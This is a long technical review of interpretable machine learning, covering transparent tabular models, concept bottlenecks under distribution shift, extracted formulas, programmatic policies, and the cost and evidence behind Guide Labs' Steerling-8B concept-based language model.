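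In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher than XGBoost on well-known small tables about diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer. For diabetes and heart disease, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. On two large collections of intensive care records, TabPFN-3 scored lower than XGBoost, with 0.792 against 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.759 against 0.792 on eICU.

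*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models, which are transparent, as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. An explainable boosting machine also beat XGBoost on Nori and colleagues' heart disease data. The strongest recent comparison, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), used a large dataset, with 88,413 people in the test set alone. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for TabICL, a pretrained model. This is good evidence of equal accuracy at that scale, but little evidence about small samples.

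*Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) covers small tables, with at most 10,000 rows, and includes logistic regression, one of the simplest readable models. Three of its 74 datasets from one benchmark show how much the ranking of models can change between datasets. The scores are AUROC.

| Dataset | TabPFN | Logistic regression | CatBoost | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.885 | 0.852 | 0.830 | 0.773 |
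| Los Angeles census sample | 0.942 | 0.881 | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Piracy | 0.604 | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.656 |

Logistic regression beat both kinds of boosted trees on breast cancer, which fits the idea that a restricted model can do well on a small table. On the census sample it was far behind all three opaque models. On piracy it was far ahead of the boosted trees, although a neural network did slightly better, at 0.778. A simple sum seems to suit only some tables, and an engineer can't tell which from the number of rows alone.

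The evidence on data efficiency is weaker for sparse trees and points scores, because comparisons such as the one on FICO's loan data don't vary the amount of training data.

### Does opaque pretraining save more data than readability?

On small tables, pretrained models such as TabPFN are probably more accurate on average than transparent models. Pretrained models now beat tuned boosted trees on most datasets in standard benchmarks, while additive models, which are transparent, typically only match boosted trees. This comparison is indirect, and it doesn't measure how many rows each method needs. A direct test would train TabPFN, an explainable boosting machine and a sparse tree on, say, 100, 300 and 1,000 rows of the same tables, and compare how many rows each needs to reach the same accuracy.

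With images, the benefit of the concepts is harder to separate from that of pretraining, because Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's concept bottleneck and its baseline both rely on CLIP's opaque pretraining. The concepts add a further gain when there are only a few images per class.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that reads a table and produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. The network is opaque, but the curves determine the prediction, and a person can plot them. If the curves are as accurate as TabPFN on small tables, an engineer could benefit from pretraining and still make each prediction with a readable model.

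The table lists the savings alongside the outside help that each method had. Its last row covers an opaque model, for comparison.

| Study | Saving | Extra labels or knowledge | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, knee x-rays | Same accuracy with about 25% of the x-rays, but 2.75 times as many labels | Ten concept labels per x-ray | Standard network without concept labels |
| Koh and colleagues, birds | None for sequential and independent bottlenecks; slight gain for the joint one in small samples | 112 attributes for each species | Standard network without concept labels |
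| Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, birds, food and textures | More accurate below ten images per class, less accurate with more | CLIP's pretraining and a selected set of concepts | Linear classifier on CLIP's raw output |
| Locatello and colleagues | No reliable saving | Unlabelled images | Less disentangled representations |
| van Steenkiste and colleagues | Faster learning for up to about 640,000 puzzles | Unlabelled images | Less disentangled representations |
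| Fokkema and colleagues, rendered images | Nearly all concepts matched with 100 labelled examples, but no clear saving over the baseline | Encoder trained without concept labels | Neural network using the same encoder |
| *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, TabPFN-3 | More accurate on 13 of 14 default datasets; saving in rows not measured | Pretraining on artificial tables | CatBoost |

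## Do transparent models carry over better to new domains?

Most of the data efficiency experiments tested models on data from the same source as the training data. But a hospital that buys a new x-ray machine needs a model that keeps working when the images change. Whether a concept bottleneck keeps working depends on the detector, which turns an image into concept values, and on the rule that turns those values into an answer.

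Suppose a bottleneck model grades arthritis by detecting features such as bone spurs and applying a rule to them. If a new machine produces grainier images, the detector may miss a spur, but the rule is still right because a spur counts towards the grade as it did before. If the hospital keeps its old machine but adopts a stricter grading standard, the detector works as well as before, but the rule gives the wrong grades.

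The new machine is an example of covariate shift, where the mix of images changes but each image keeps the same correct concept labels. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that a single detector could then be right for both sets of images. Training on the old images may not find that detector, because a detector that relies partly on the old machine's contrast can fit those images just as well. The paper therefore uses the measured difference between the two sets as a proxy for how far the detector's concepts can be trusted.

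According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), neither standard transfer learning nor the usual ways of adapting a model can guarantee good predictions once the relationship between inputs and outcome changes. A readable rule has the same limitation, but it can be refitted without changing the concept detector. *Tree of Concepts* (2026) proposes a clinical model designed for this kind of refitting. Its concepts are the groups of patients at the ends of a fixed decision tree. One network predicts a patient's group, and a separate final layer can be refitted as clinical practice changes. However, the first network is also trained on the error in the final prediction, so concept leakage remains possible.

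### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues tested whether bottlenecks resist misleading backgrounds, using a dataset now known as TravelingBirds. They randomly assigned each species a category of scene, then cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from that category. In the training images, all robins might appear against the sky. They then shuffled the assignments for the test images, so all robins might appear on grass instead.

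| Model | Species wrong, original photographs | Species wrong, shuffled backgrounds | Concepts wrong, original photographs | Concepts wrong, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The researchers trained separate models for the two datasets, so the table doesn't show how one model's accuracy changes between familiar and unfamiliar images. Still, all three bottlenecks were less accurate than the standard network on the original photographs and 13 to 15 percentage points more accurate on the images with shuffled backgrounds.

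Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to species sharing concepts. If 40 of the 200 species have black wings, black wings appear against 40 kinds of background in training, and no single background is a strong clue to them. A network could still predict black wings by memorising all 40 backgrounds, because the background determines the species in the training images and the species determines every attribute label. But recognising a black wing is easier than memorising that list. The detectors apparently still used the backgrounds to some extent, since they got about 8 of the 112 attributes wrong per bird, compared with about 4 on the original photographs.

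The rule from attributes to species could not fail in this test, because a robin has the same recorded attributes on grass as in the sky. The test also lacked a multitask network, so the extra concept labels may account for some of the advantage. Koh and colleagues call it a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. Waterbirds, for example, has only two kinds of background, and a concept such as webbed feet would usually appear with water, so a bottleneck would have much less protection there.

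### Unfamiliar combinations of concepts

A detector can also fail when familiar attributes appear in a new combination. *SUB* (2025) tests this with artificial images in which a bird has one attribute that its species normally lacks. On the original bird photographs, concept models recognised attributes with up to 96.7% accuracy. On the altered birds, the best model detected the new attribute only 45.7% of the time, while people were right 94.0% of the time. Models that correctly stopped reporting the old attribute often failed to report the new one.

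Models may do worse on the artificial images because they recognise the species and report its usual attributes, a strategy that fails on a bird with an unusual wing. This would also explain why the best models are much more accurate than people on the original photographs, where annotators identified the benchmark's attributes with 79.4% accuracy. The artificial images may also be harder for models in other ways.

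Corrections can also work less well on unfamiliar images. Some newer concept models represent each concept by a list of numbers, which leaves more room for leakage. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) plotted these lists in two dimensions. In some designs, unfamiliar images moved them outside their usual range, and correcting every concept did not bring them back. The rule then receives values unlike those it was trained on. A bottleneck with one number per concept avoids this if all the numbers are overwritten, because nothing from the image is left.

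### Concepts from image regions

Switching from photographs to drawings changes an image much more than switching the background does. *DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2024) tested concept models on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, embroideries, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. In their method, an existing segmentation or detection network cuts regions out of 50 training photographs per class. CLIP turns each region into a list of numbers, and clustering groups similar regions into 2,048 concepts. A new image's score on a concept is its similarity to the centre of that cluster, and a weighted sum of the scores gives the class.

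They compared three versions of DCBM with DN-CBM, another readable model built on the same CLIP network. DN-CBM finds its concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites CLIP's numbers as a few active features. The autoencoder was trained on 3.3 million captioned images. The table gives error rates on the same 200 classes.

| Model | Photographs | Renditions | Increase, in points |
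|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM | 16.4% | 55.2% | 38.8 |
| DCBM with SAM 2 | 21.1% | 48.5% | 27.4 |
| DCBM with Grounding DINO | 22.6% | 47.2% | 24.6 |
| DCBM with Mask R-CNN | 22.2% | 44.6% | 22.4 |

DCBM was clearly better on the renditions, though its best version still got nearly half of them wrong. Since both methods use readable concepts, the difference must come from how they choose or weight them. An engineer would need the score of an ordinary linear classifier on the same CLIP features to find out whether concepts help at all. Prasse and colleagues don't report that score for the renditions, but on ordinary ImageNet photographs the classifier beat the Mask R-CNN version of DCBM by 83.9% to 77.8% over all 1,000 classes.

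CLIP can classify an image without further training by choosing the class name that matches it best. The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), reports that fitting a linear classifier to ImageNet instead raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but lowered it by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, which consists of renditions. This suggests that fitting a classifier closely to photographs can make it slightly worse on other kinds of image. DCBM fits the photographs less closely than DN-CBM does, which might explain part of its advantage regardless of its concepts.

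Much of CLIP's ability to recognise a painted dog probably comes from its pretraining. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models were robust to several shifts from ImageNet, while networks trained only on ImageNet were not. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, this robustness shrank but remained significant for almost all pretraining datasets. Engineers can also preserve robustness in models without readable parts. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) mixes the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks, and reports better accuracy on ImageNet and five shifted versions of it.

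Prasse and colleagues compared DCBM with a linear classifier on two other datasets. On MiT-States, the task is to name an object whatever its state, and half the test images show states that the object didn't have in training, such as a mouldy tomato. DCBM reached about 43%, which was better than the linear classifier's 37.3% but worse than the 48.1% that CLIP reached without further training. On a set of animal photographs from social media, versions of DCBM scored between 81.8% and 87.9%, against 84.5% for the linear classifier. That test set has only about 132 images, so the best version's lead is four or five photographs.

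### Masking parts of an image

One remedy for misleading backgrounds is to make the network discard most of the image. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) adds small networks that produce a mask at several stages of an image classifier. Each mask marks locations as 1 or 0, and multiplying the features by the mask erases those at locations marked 0. The mask networks learn from the class labels alone. On datasets with misleading backgrounds, training also penalises masks that keep more or less than a target share of the locations. The target starts at 100% and gradually falls to 25% or 35%.

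They tested four versions of AIM on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a network already trained on ImageNet. The table shows the ordinary network and two of the versions. "On bird" is the share of a post-hoc heat map that falls on the bird. Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracy. In the 100% dataset, every training image has a background that matches the type of bird.

| Version | TravelingBirds accuracy | On bird | Waterbirds 95% accuracy | On bird | Waterbirds 100% accuracy | On bird |
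|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 59.5% | 74.4% | 81.6% | 68.3% | 39.6% | 57.2% |
| Masks at two stages, 25% kept | 77.4% | 85.0% | 92.7% | 75.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Masks at three stages, 35% kept | 71.5% | 72.6% | 90.7% | 63.0% | 77.1% | 57.2% |

Accuracy rose substantially on all three datasets without anyone having to label concepts or outline birds. The ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny classified 59.5% of TravelingBirds images correctly, compared with 51.8% for Koh and colleagues' best bottlenecks. The two studies used different networks and training procedures, but a better opaque network may help as much as a bottleneck does.

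It is less clear why AIM works. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network forced to discard some features will keep those that generalise best. But when the background matches the bird type in every training image, the network can also predict the label perfectly from a mask that keeps a quarter of the background. The network may favour the bird because of its earlier ImageNet training. With masks at three stages, accuracy on the 100% version of Waterbirds rose by 37.5 points, while the share of the heat map on the bird stayed the same. That share fell slightly on the other two datasets. Either the heat maps are a poor measure of what the network uses, or much of the gain comes from something else, such as the added layers.

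The researchers call the masks inherently interpretable, because anything a mask erases cannot affect the layers after it. But each location in a deep layer combines information from a wider area of the image, so a kept location on the bird's wing can still contain information about the water around it. The mask shows where the remaining features are, but not what they respond to.

### Equations extracted from a network

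A model whose inputs are measured quantities, such as masses and distances, doesn't need a concept detector, and its readable part can be a formula. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) extracted such formulas from graph networks. A graph network represents a system as a set of linked objects. One function computes a message for each linked pair, and another predicts something about an object from the sum of the messages it receives. In a planetary system, the messages could represent gravitational forces and the prediction could be an acceleration.

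The extraction has three steps:

1. Train the network with a penalty that pushes most of the numbers in each message to zero.
2. Record the inputs and outputs of each function, then search for a short formula that reproduces them. The search, known as symbolic regression, combines operations such as addition, division and powers, and picks the formula where extra complexity reduces the error most sharply.
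3. Put the formulas in place of the functions and refit their constants to the original data.

Splitting the network makes the search much easier. If each of two functions has a billion candidate formulas, there are 10¹⁸ combinations to consider when searching for both at once, but only two billion formulas when searching for each separately. The method recovered several known force laws from simulated particles, though it sometimes failed, especially when training hadn't compressed the messages.

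The researchers then used a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos. The task was to predict how much more matter than average surrounds each halo, using the properties of its neighbours. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

To test it on unfamiliar cases, they withheld the 20% of halos in the densest surroundings and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. The search found a formula of the same form. The network's error more than doubled, from 0.063 on the training halos to 0.142 on the withheld ones, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089.

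For example, suppose a force follows 1/r² and the training data cover distances from 1 to 2. Many networks continue in a straight line beyond their data. A network that follows the tangent to the curve at r = 2 would predict zero force at r = 3 and −0.25 at r = 4, so the predicted force changes direction. The true force at r = 4 is 0.0625, and a model that has found the formula 1/r² predicts it exactly.

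But a readable formula can also be wrong. The formula 4^(1 − r) agrees with 1/r² at both ends of the training range and differs from it by about 0.06 at r = 1.5, but at r = 4 it gives a quarter of the true force. The halo result is therefore good evidence that the extracted formula was close to the real relationship, though it comes from one simulation and one way of withholding data. Physics also suits this method because many of its laws are short formulas.

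### Short programs for driving and mazes

Researchers have made a similar claim about control, where a policy chooses each action from what an agent observes. A programmatic policy is a short program, such as one that holds a racing car's engine at one speed near the centre of the track and at a slightly lower speed elsewhere. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reported that neural policies crashed significantly more often than programs on unfamiliar tracks in TORCS, a racing simulator. It added that the programs' generalisation still had much room for improvement.

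Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs generalised because they drove more slowly. In earlier work, programs had taken 2:38 per lap on the harder training track, compared with 1:49 for neural policies. Rajabpour and colleagues halved the reward for speed and retrained the neural policies.

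With the original reward, all three neural policies crashed on every unfamiliar track. With the cautious reward, 13 of 30 training runs learned to complete the easier training track, and about three-quarters of those policies also completed each of its two test tracks. On the harder training track, only 4 of 15 runs succeeded, but all four policies completed both test tracks. This is a practical solution because a developer can discard the failed runs before release, although the programs generalised in all three runs.

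In Karel, a set of grid puzzles, the important difference was what each policy could observe. The programs read only the cells next to the agent, while one of the neural policies had received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small neural network the same nearby cells plus its own last action. The policies were trained on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells and then tested on grids of 100 × 100. The table shows their average scores on the small and large grids, with 1 as a perfect score.

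| Puzzle | Program | Network with the whole grid | Network with nearby cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The opaque network with restricted inputs matched or beat the program on every large grid. An agent that sees only nearby cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. Restricting the inputs produced the generalisation, even though the network's policy was not readable.

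Neither kind of policy was reliable at leaving a parking space tighter than any in training. Programs succeeded in 26% of training cases and 16% of test cases, while neural policies succeeded in 86% of training cases and 18% of test cases. However, 2 of the 30 programs solved every test case, and none of the 15 neural policies did.

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that programs would have a clearer advantage on problems that need an organised memory. In a maze with few walls, for instance, an agent has to keep track of where it has been. A language model wrote a program that searched such mazes outwards from the start and solved both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 maps perfectly. A neural policy with memory scored about 0.1 on both. The comparison was uneven because the program could jump between distant cells while searching, and the language model had probably seen this standard algorithm many times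 in its training data.

### Disentangled representations in new settings

A disentangled representation, which keeps factors such as colour and position in separate numbers, should in principle handle new combinations of them, such as a red object on the left when earlier red objects were all on the right. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020) proposed a way to test transfer. The researchers first train an encoder on unlabelled images. They then train a second model to recover the factors from the encoder's output, leaving out some values of one factor, such as certain colours. They test this second model on images with the missing values and measure its error on the other factors.

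The benefit of disentanglement depends on whether the encoder has seen the missing values. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports that more disentangled representations consistently gave lower errors when the encoder had seen them. Disentanglement made little difference when the images showed a cube in four colours that were also new to the encoder, so the separate numbers are useful only while the opaque encoder computes them correctly.

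A model may fail to generalise to new combinations of factors even when it represents each factor correctly and separately. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) describes the evidence on this as mixed and examines the layers after the representation. Those layers usually mix the factors together again, so a network can memorise the combinations it has seen instead of learning how each factor works. In the paper, forcing the network to render the factors separately as images before combining them improved generalisation to new combinations and reduced the data required.

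### Which changes favour readable structure?

A readable model is most likely to work in a new setting when its inputs keep their meaning, they can still be measured reliably, and the rule connecting them to the answer stays the same. The dark matter formula met all three conditions, because the simulation supplied every mass and position. An image model with a concept bottleneck has to detect its concepts first. It can therefore have an advantage when a misleading background is linked more closely to the answer than to any one concept, but it may lose it when the objects look different or combine familiar features in new ways. Varied pretraining data probably matter more than readability for handling those changes.

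When the rule changes, a transparent model is wrong until it is updated, just like an opaque one. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) proposes adapting bottlenecks automatically after deployment. An engineer can refit the last layer of an opaque network, but that requires labelled examples from the new setting. With a bottleneck, the engineer may be able to write the new rule by hand. For example, if a hospital decides that any bone spur now means at least grade 2, an engineer can add that condition without collecting new x-rays.

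## What does it cost to train a language model with readable parts?

A concept bottleneck for classifying birds can work with about a hundred attributes. A language model writes about nearly everything, so its bottleneck needs concepts for law, cooking and computer code, and labels showing where each concept occurs in the training text. Sun and colleagues (2025) applied their concept bottleneck large language model (CB-LLM) only to narrow tasks. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, ChatGPT supplied its concepts, which for a set of news articles were categories such as world, sport, business and technology news.

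Guide Labs, the company behind that paper, tried to cover general text. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Julius Adebayo, who led the earlier studies of heat maps and planted faults, supervised the work. Making a model's parts readable could require labelling effort or extra computation, or it could reduce accuracy. The evidence is much better for the first two effects than for the third.

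### Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens

Guide Labs produced its labels almost entirely by machine:

1. It cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, typically a few sentences long. Mistral-Small-3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, gave each chunk 10 to 15 free-form tags, which came to 14 million different tags.
2. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. Mistral named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left just over 33,000 concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* gives "SQL Query Keywords" and "Wide-Angle Photography" as examples.
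3. A classifier built on a 0.6-billion-parameter model learned to assign these concepts from 2.3 million chunks. It then labelled the whole corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

The last step took about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token. That is 2.4% of the 7.6 × 10²² operations that Guide Labs used to train Steerling. The first step added some more. Producing the labels needed so little compute only because other companies had already trained and published Mistral and the model behind the classifier.

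The labels are also noisy. Mistral rated the classifier's choices for unseen chunks on a scale of 1 to 5, where 2 means a tangential connection and 3 a moderate one. The choices averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for the concepts derived directly from the tags.

### How the model splits a score

Steerling's main body is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. At each position in the text it produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model multiplies h by a list of weights W for each candidate token to get that token's score. Steerling first rewrites h as a sum of three parts:

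h = k + u + e

The first part, k, adds up the known concepts. Each has its own learned list of 4,096 numbers, called its direction, which the model multiplies by the concept's activation, a number between 0 and 1. The second part, u, does the same for about 100,000 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The remainder, e, is whatever the first two leave out. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, the score splits in the same way:

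score = k·W + u·W + e·W

For example, if "paperback" has a score of 6.0, a publishing concept might contribute 2.7, other known concepts 0.8, unknown concepts 2.1 and the remainder 0.4. In the final version of the model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any token.

The split is exact because the model calculates the remainder by subtraction. If the model had missed the publishing concept and the other concepts had stayed the same, the remainder would have been 3.1 and the score would still have been 6.0. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says the direct path from hidden state to output has been removed. But when the remainder is included, the output layer receives the same hidden state as it would without the concepts, so an exact split is not evidence that the model depends on its concepts.

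The size of the remainder and the effect of removing it are better evidence. Guide Labs reports that known and unknown concepts together account for over 84% of the contribution to each token's score. This measure ignores the signs of the contributions, so it can understate the remainder's effect on the score. If the known part contributes +5, the unknown part −4 and the remainder +1, the concepts count for 90% even though the remainder supplies half of the final score of 2.

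The company also found that removing the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Training without a remainder did more harm. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing scores 25%. Guide Labs therefore kept the remainder.

### Four losses

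Steerling is a diffusion language model. Training hides some of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to fill them in. When it writes, it completes one block of 64 tokens at a time and can fill the positions within a block in any order. Training minimises the sum of four losses, all with equal weight:

1. The language loss penalises wrong guesses for the hidden tokens.
2. The concept loss compares the known concepts with the chunk's labels. A label doesn't show which token expresses the concept, so the software calculates the probability that at least one hidden token does. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 for three tokens, that is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8.
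3. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever is left of h after subtracting the correctly labelled known concepts.
4. The independence loss penalises linear correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they don't carry the same information.

Early in training, the output layer receives the correct concepts instead of the model's predictions, to limit concept leakage. It receives the correct concepts less often as training goes on, and by the end it receives only the model's predictions.

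Nobody had established good defaults for some of the choices this design required. Guide Labs chose diffusion partly because the hidden-token marker gives the model a learned way to represent missing input, which helps measure how much each word of a prompt matters. In a small trial, gradually hiding more of the text during training looked slightly better than hiding a random share throughout. In the full run, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter of that peak.

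The engineers traced the decline to the heavy masking only after the run, when they compared the accuracy curves with the masking schedule. Mid-training, a second run on another 150 billion tokens, used random masking and a different mix of data, and raised the MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4%. The concepts inside the model don't seem to have helped the engineers find this fault.

### Suppressing a concept

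To suppress a concept, the software subtracts its direction from the hidden states, from a chosen layer onwards. It also lowers the scores of tokens that the direction favours. If a is the direction's effect on a token and s is the chosen strength, the token's score falls by

s × max(0, a)

Without the max, the subtraction would also raise the scores of unrelated words, which would start to fill the text. Suppose the publishing direction has an effect of +2 on "paperback" and −1 on "problem". With s = 3, plain subtraction would lower the score for "paperback" by 6 and raise the score for "problem" by 3. With the max, the score for "problem" stays the same.

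Guide Labs measured the reverse operation, amplification, on 72 randomly chosen concepts. Mistral rated each passage from 0 to 2 on both how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

| Version of Steerling and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
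| Before mid-training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before mid-training, concept amplified | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, concept amplified | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Amplification expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the text read worse. Even after mid-training, which included training the model to respond to amplified concepts, amplification's combined score only matched the score a prompt had achieved before mid-training. There is less evidence on suppression. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) demonstrates it on a prompt that had led the model to write instructions for explosive devices, but a single demonstration doesn't show how often suppression works or what else it changes.

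### Retrieving similar training text

Steerling's software can also list training text related to a passage the model has written. A separate embedding model produced an index of all 11 billion chunks of training text. The software averages the hidden states across the passage, and a small network converts the average into an embedding that can be compared with those in the index. The software then returns the chunks with the most similar embeddings.

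The search finds similar text, which may not have caused the output. If the training data contain a thousand near-copies of a recipe, deleting the one that the search returns would probably change nothing. Quite different documents might have mattered more, by teaching the model something general, and never appear in the list. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* says that the method doesn't estimate the effect of removing a training example. The company's posts are less careful and imply causation. The release announcement refers to training data that "drove the output", and *Alignment Without Retraining* refers to documents that "shaped" it.

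### Small models with and without concepts

The best evidence about accuracy comes from small models. Guide Labs trained four families of models on the same text: ordinary autoregressive models, which predict the next token; diffusion models like Steerling; and a version of each with the concept module. For each family, it trained four to six model sizes at each of four computing budgets and estimated the lowest loss achievable with each budget.

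The budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, about a 50-fold range, although the paper describes it as three orders of magnitude. The models with and without concepts have only two budgets exactly in common. The table gives the fitted results with 90% intervals.

| Family | Exponent of loss | Estimated loss floor, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 (1.522 to 1.928) |
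| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 (0.490 to 1.587) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 (1.950 to 2.839) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.942 (0.137 to 2.471) |

The exponent describes how quickly loss falls as computation grows. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss of an ordinary autoregressive model by 10^−0.060, a drop of 13%, compared with 15% for an autoregressive model with concepts. The best model size also grows faster with computation when the model has concepts. Its exponent rises from 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) to 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) for autoregressive models, and from 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) to 0.686 for diffusion models.

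Guide Labs summarises these changes as a small, fixed offset, but a fixed difference between exponents makes the ratio between the two losses change as computation grows. If the fits held indefinitely, the models with concepts would eventually reach a lower loss than the ordinary ones.

The researchers give a more ordinary explanation for the steeper slopes. Every model has the same number of concepts, so the concept module takes up a larger share of smaller models, reaching about 89% of the parameters in the smallest one. That probably raises the loss of the smallest models and makes the improvement with size look faster. The published exponents also don't show how much higher the loss is with concepts at a given budget, which is what an engineer would most like to know.

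The lower floors don't prove a gain either. The floor is the loss a model family would approach with unlimited parameters and data, a scale far beyond anything Guide Labs trained. In both pairs, the interval with concepts overlaps the interval without them. For autoregressive models, the floor should also mostly reflect how unpredictable the text is, and adding a module doesn't change that. The smallest models' handicap probably led the fitting procedure to estimate a lower floor.

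Guide Labs also used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict Steerling's loss. The forecast was 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72. Steerling gave the right token a typical probability of 6.6%, compared with the 7.4% implied by the forecast. The forecast was fairly good, given that Steerling's training used almost 250 times as much computation as that of the largest small model, and it would help someone plan a similar model. It can't be used to measure how much the concepts add to the loss, because every model behind it had them.

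The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling's 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs expects this share to fall below 1% in the largest models if the number of concepts stays the same, but it also hopes to reach millions of concepts. Each known concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, one to detect it and one for its direction, so a million known concepts would take about 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now. Compressing the lists, as Guide Labs already does for the unknown concepts, would reduce that number.

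### The comparison with other 8B models

Guide Labs also compares Steerling with six published models of similar size, which it says used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks and the others averaged 57.8%, so Steerling's score was about 11% lower, close to the company's figure of roughly 10%. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

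| Model | Seven benchmarks | GSM8K | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 44.4% | 52.9% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 13.1% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 17.4% | 54.6% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 48.7% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 46.4% | 62.8% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 70.3% | 60.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 67.5% | 67.3% |

Steerling beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall only because of GSM8K. On the other six benchmarks, it does slightly worse than both. Before mid-training, it scored 14.0% on GSM8K, about the same as LLaMA2. Mid-training added a large amount of maths text, which is a more likely explanation for the gain than the concepts.

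The training text also differs in that about 40% of Steerling's pretraining data consists of questions and answers that a language model wrote from web pages. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, while the five tuned models in that comparison averaged 45.4%.

Guide Labs would need to train a diffusion model of 8 billion parameters without concepts, on the same text and in the same way, to measure how concepts affect training efficiency at this size. The company reports no such model, and training one would be expensive, since Steerling's main run took 320 graphics processors about 21 days. Without it, the comparison shows that a model with a concept module can match some older open models, but not that concepts make training more efficient.

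### Do the concepts mean what their labels say?

A forum post with the same title as the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that a loss which matches activations to labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The remainder makes this somewhat more plausible, because it can make up for any concept that the model misses. The model loses little accuracy when the remainder is dropped, which partly answers the objection. However, that test keeps the unknown concepts, and training pushes them to capture whatever the labelled ones do not. Removing both the remainder and the unknown concepts would show how much the model can do with labelled concepts alone.

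Amplifying concepts gives stronger evidence that they affect the text. Before mid-training, amplifying a concept raised its average rating from 0.03 to 1.07 out of 2, so many concepts do shift the text towards their labelled subjects. But roughly a third of the concepts, apparently the less common ones, never became active at any amplification strength.

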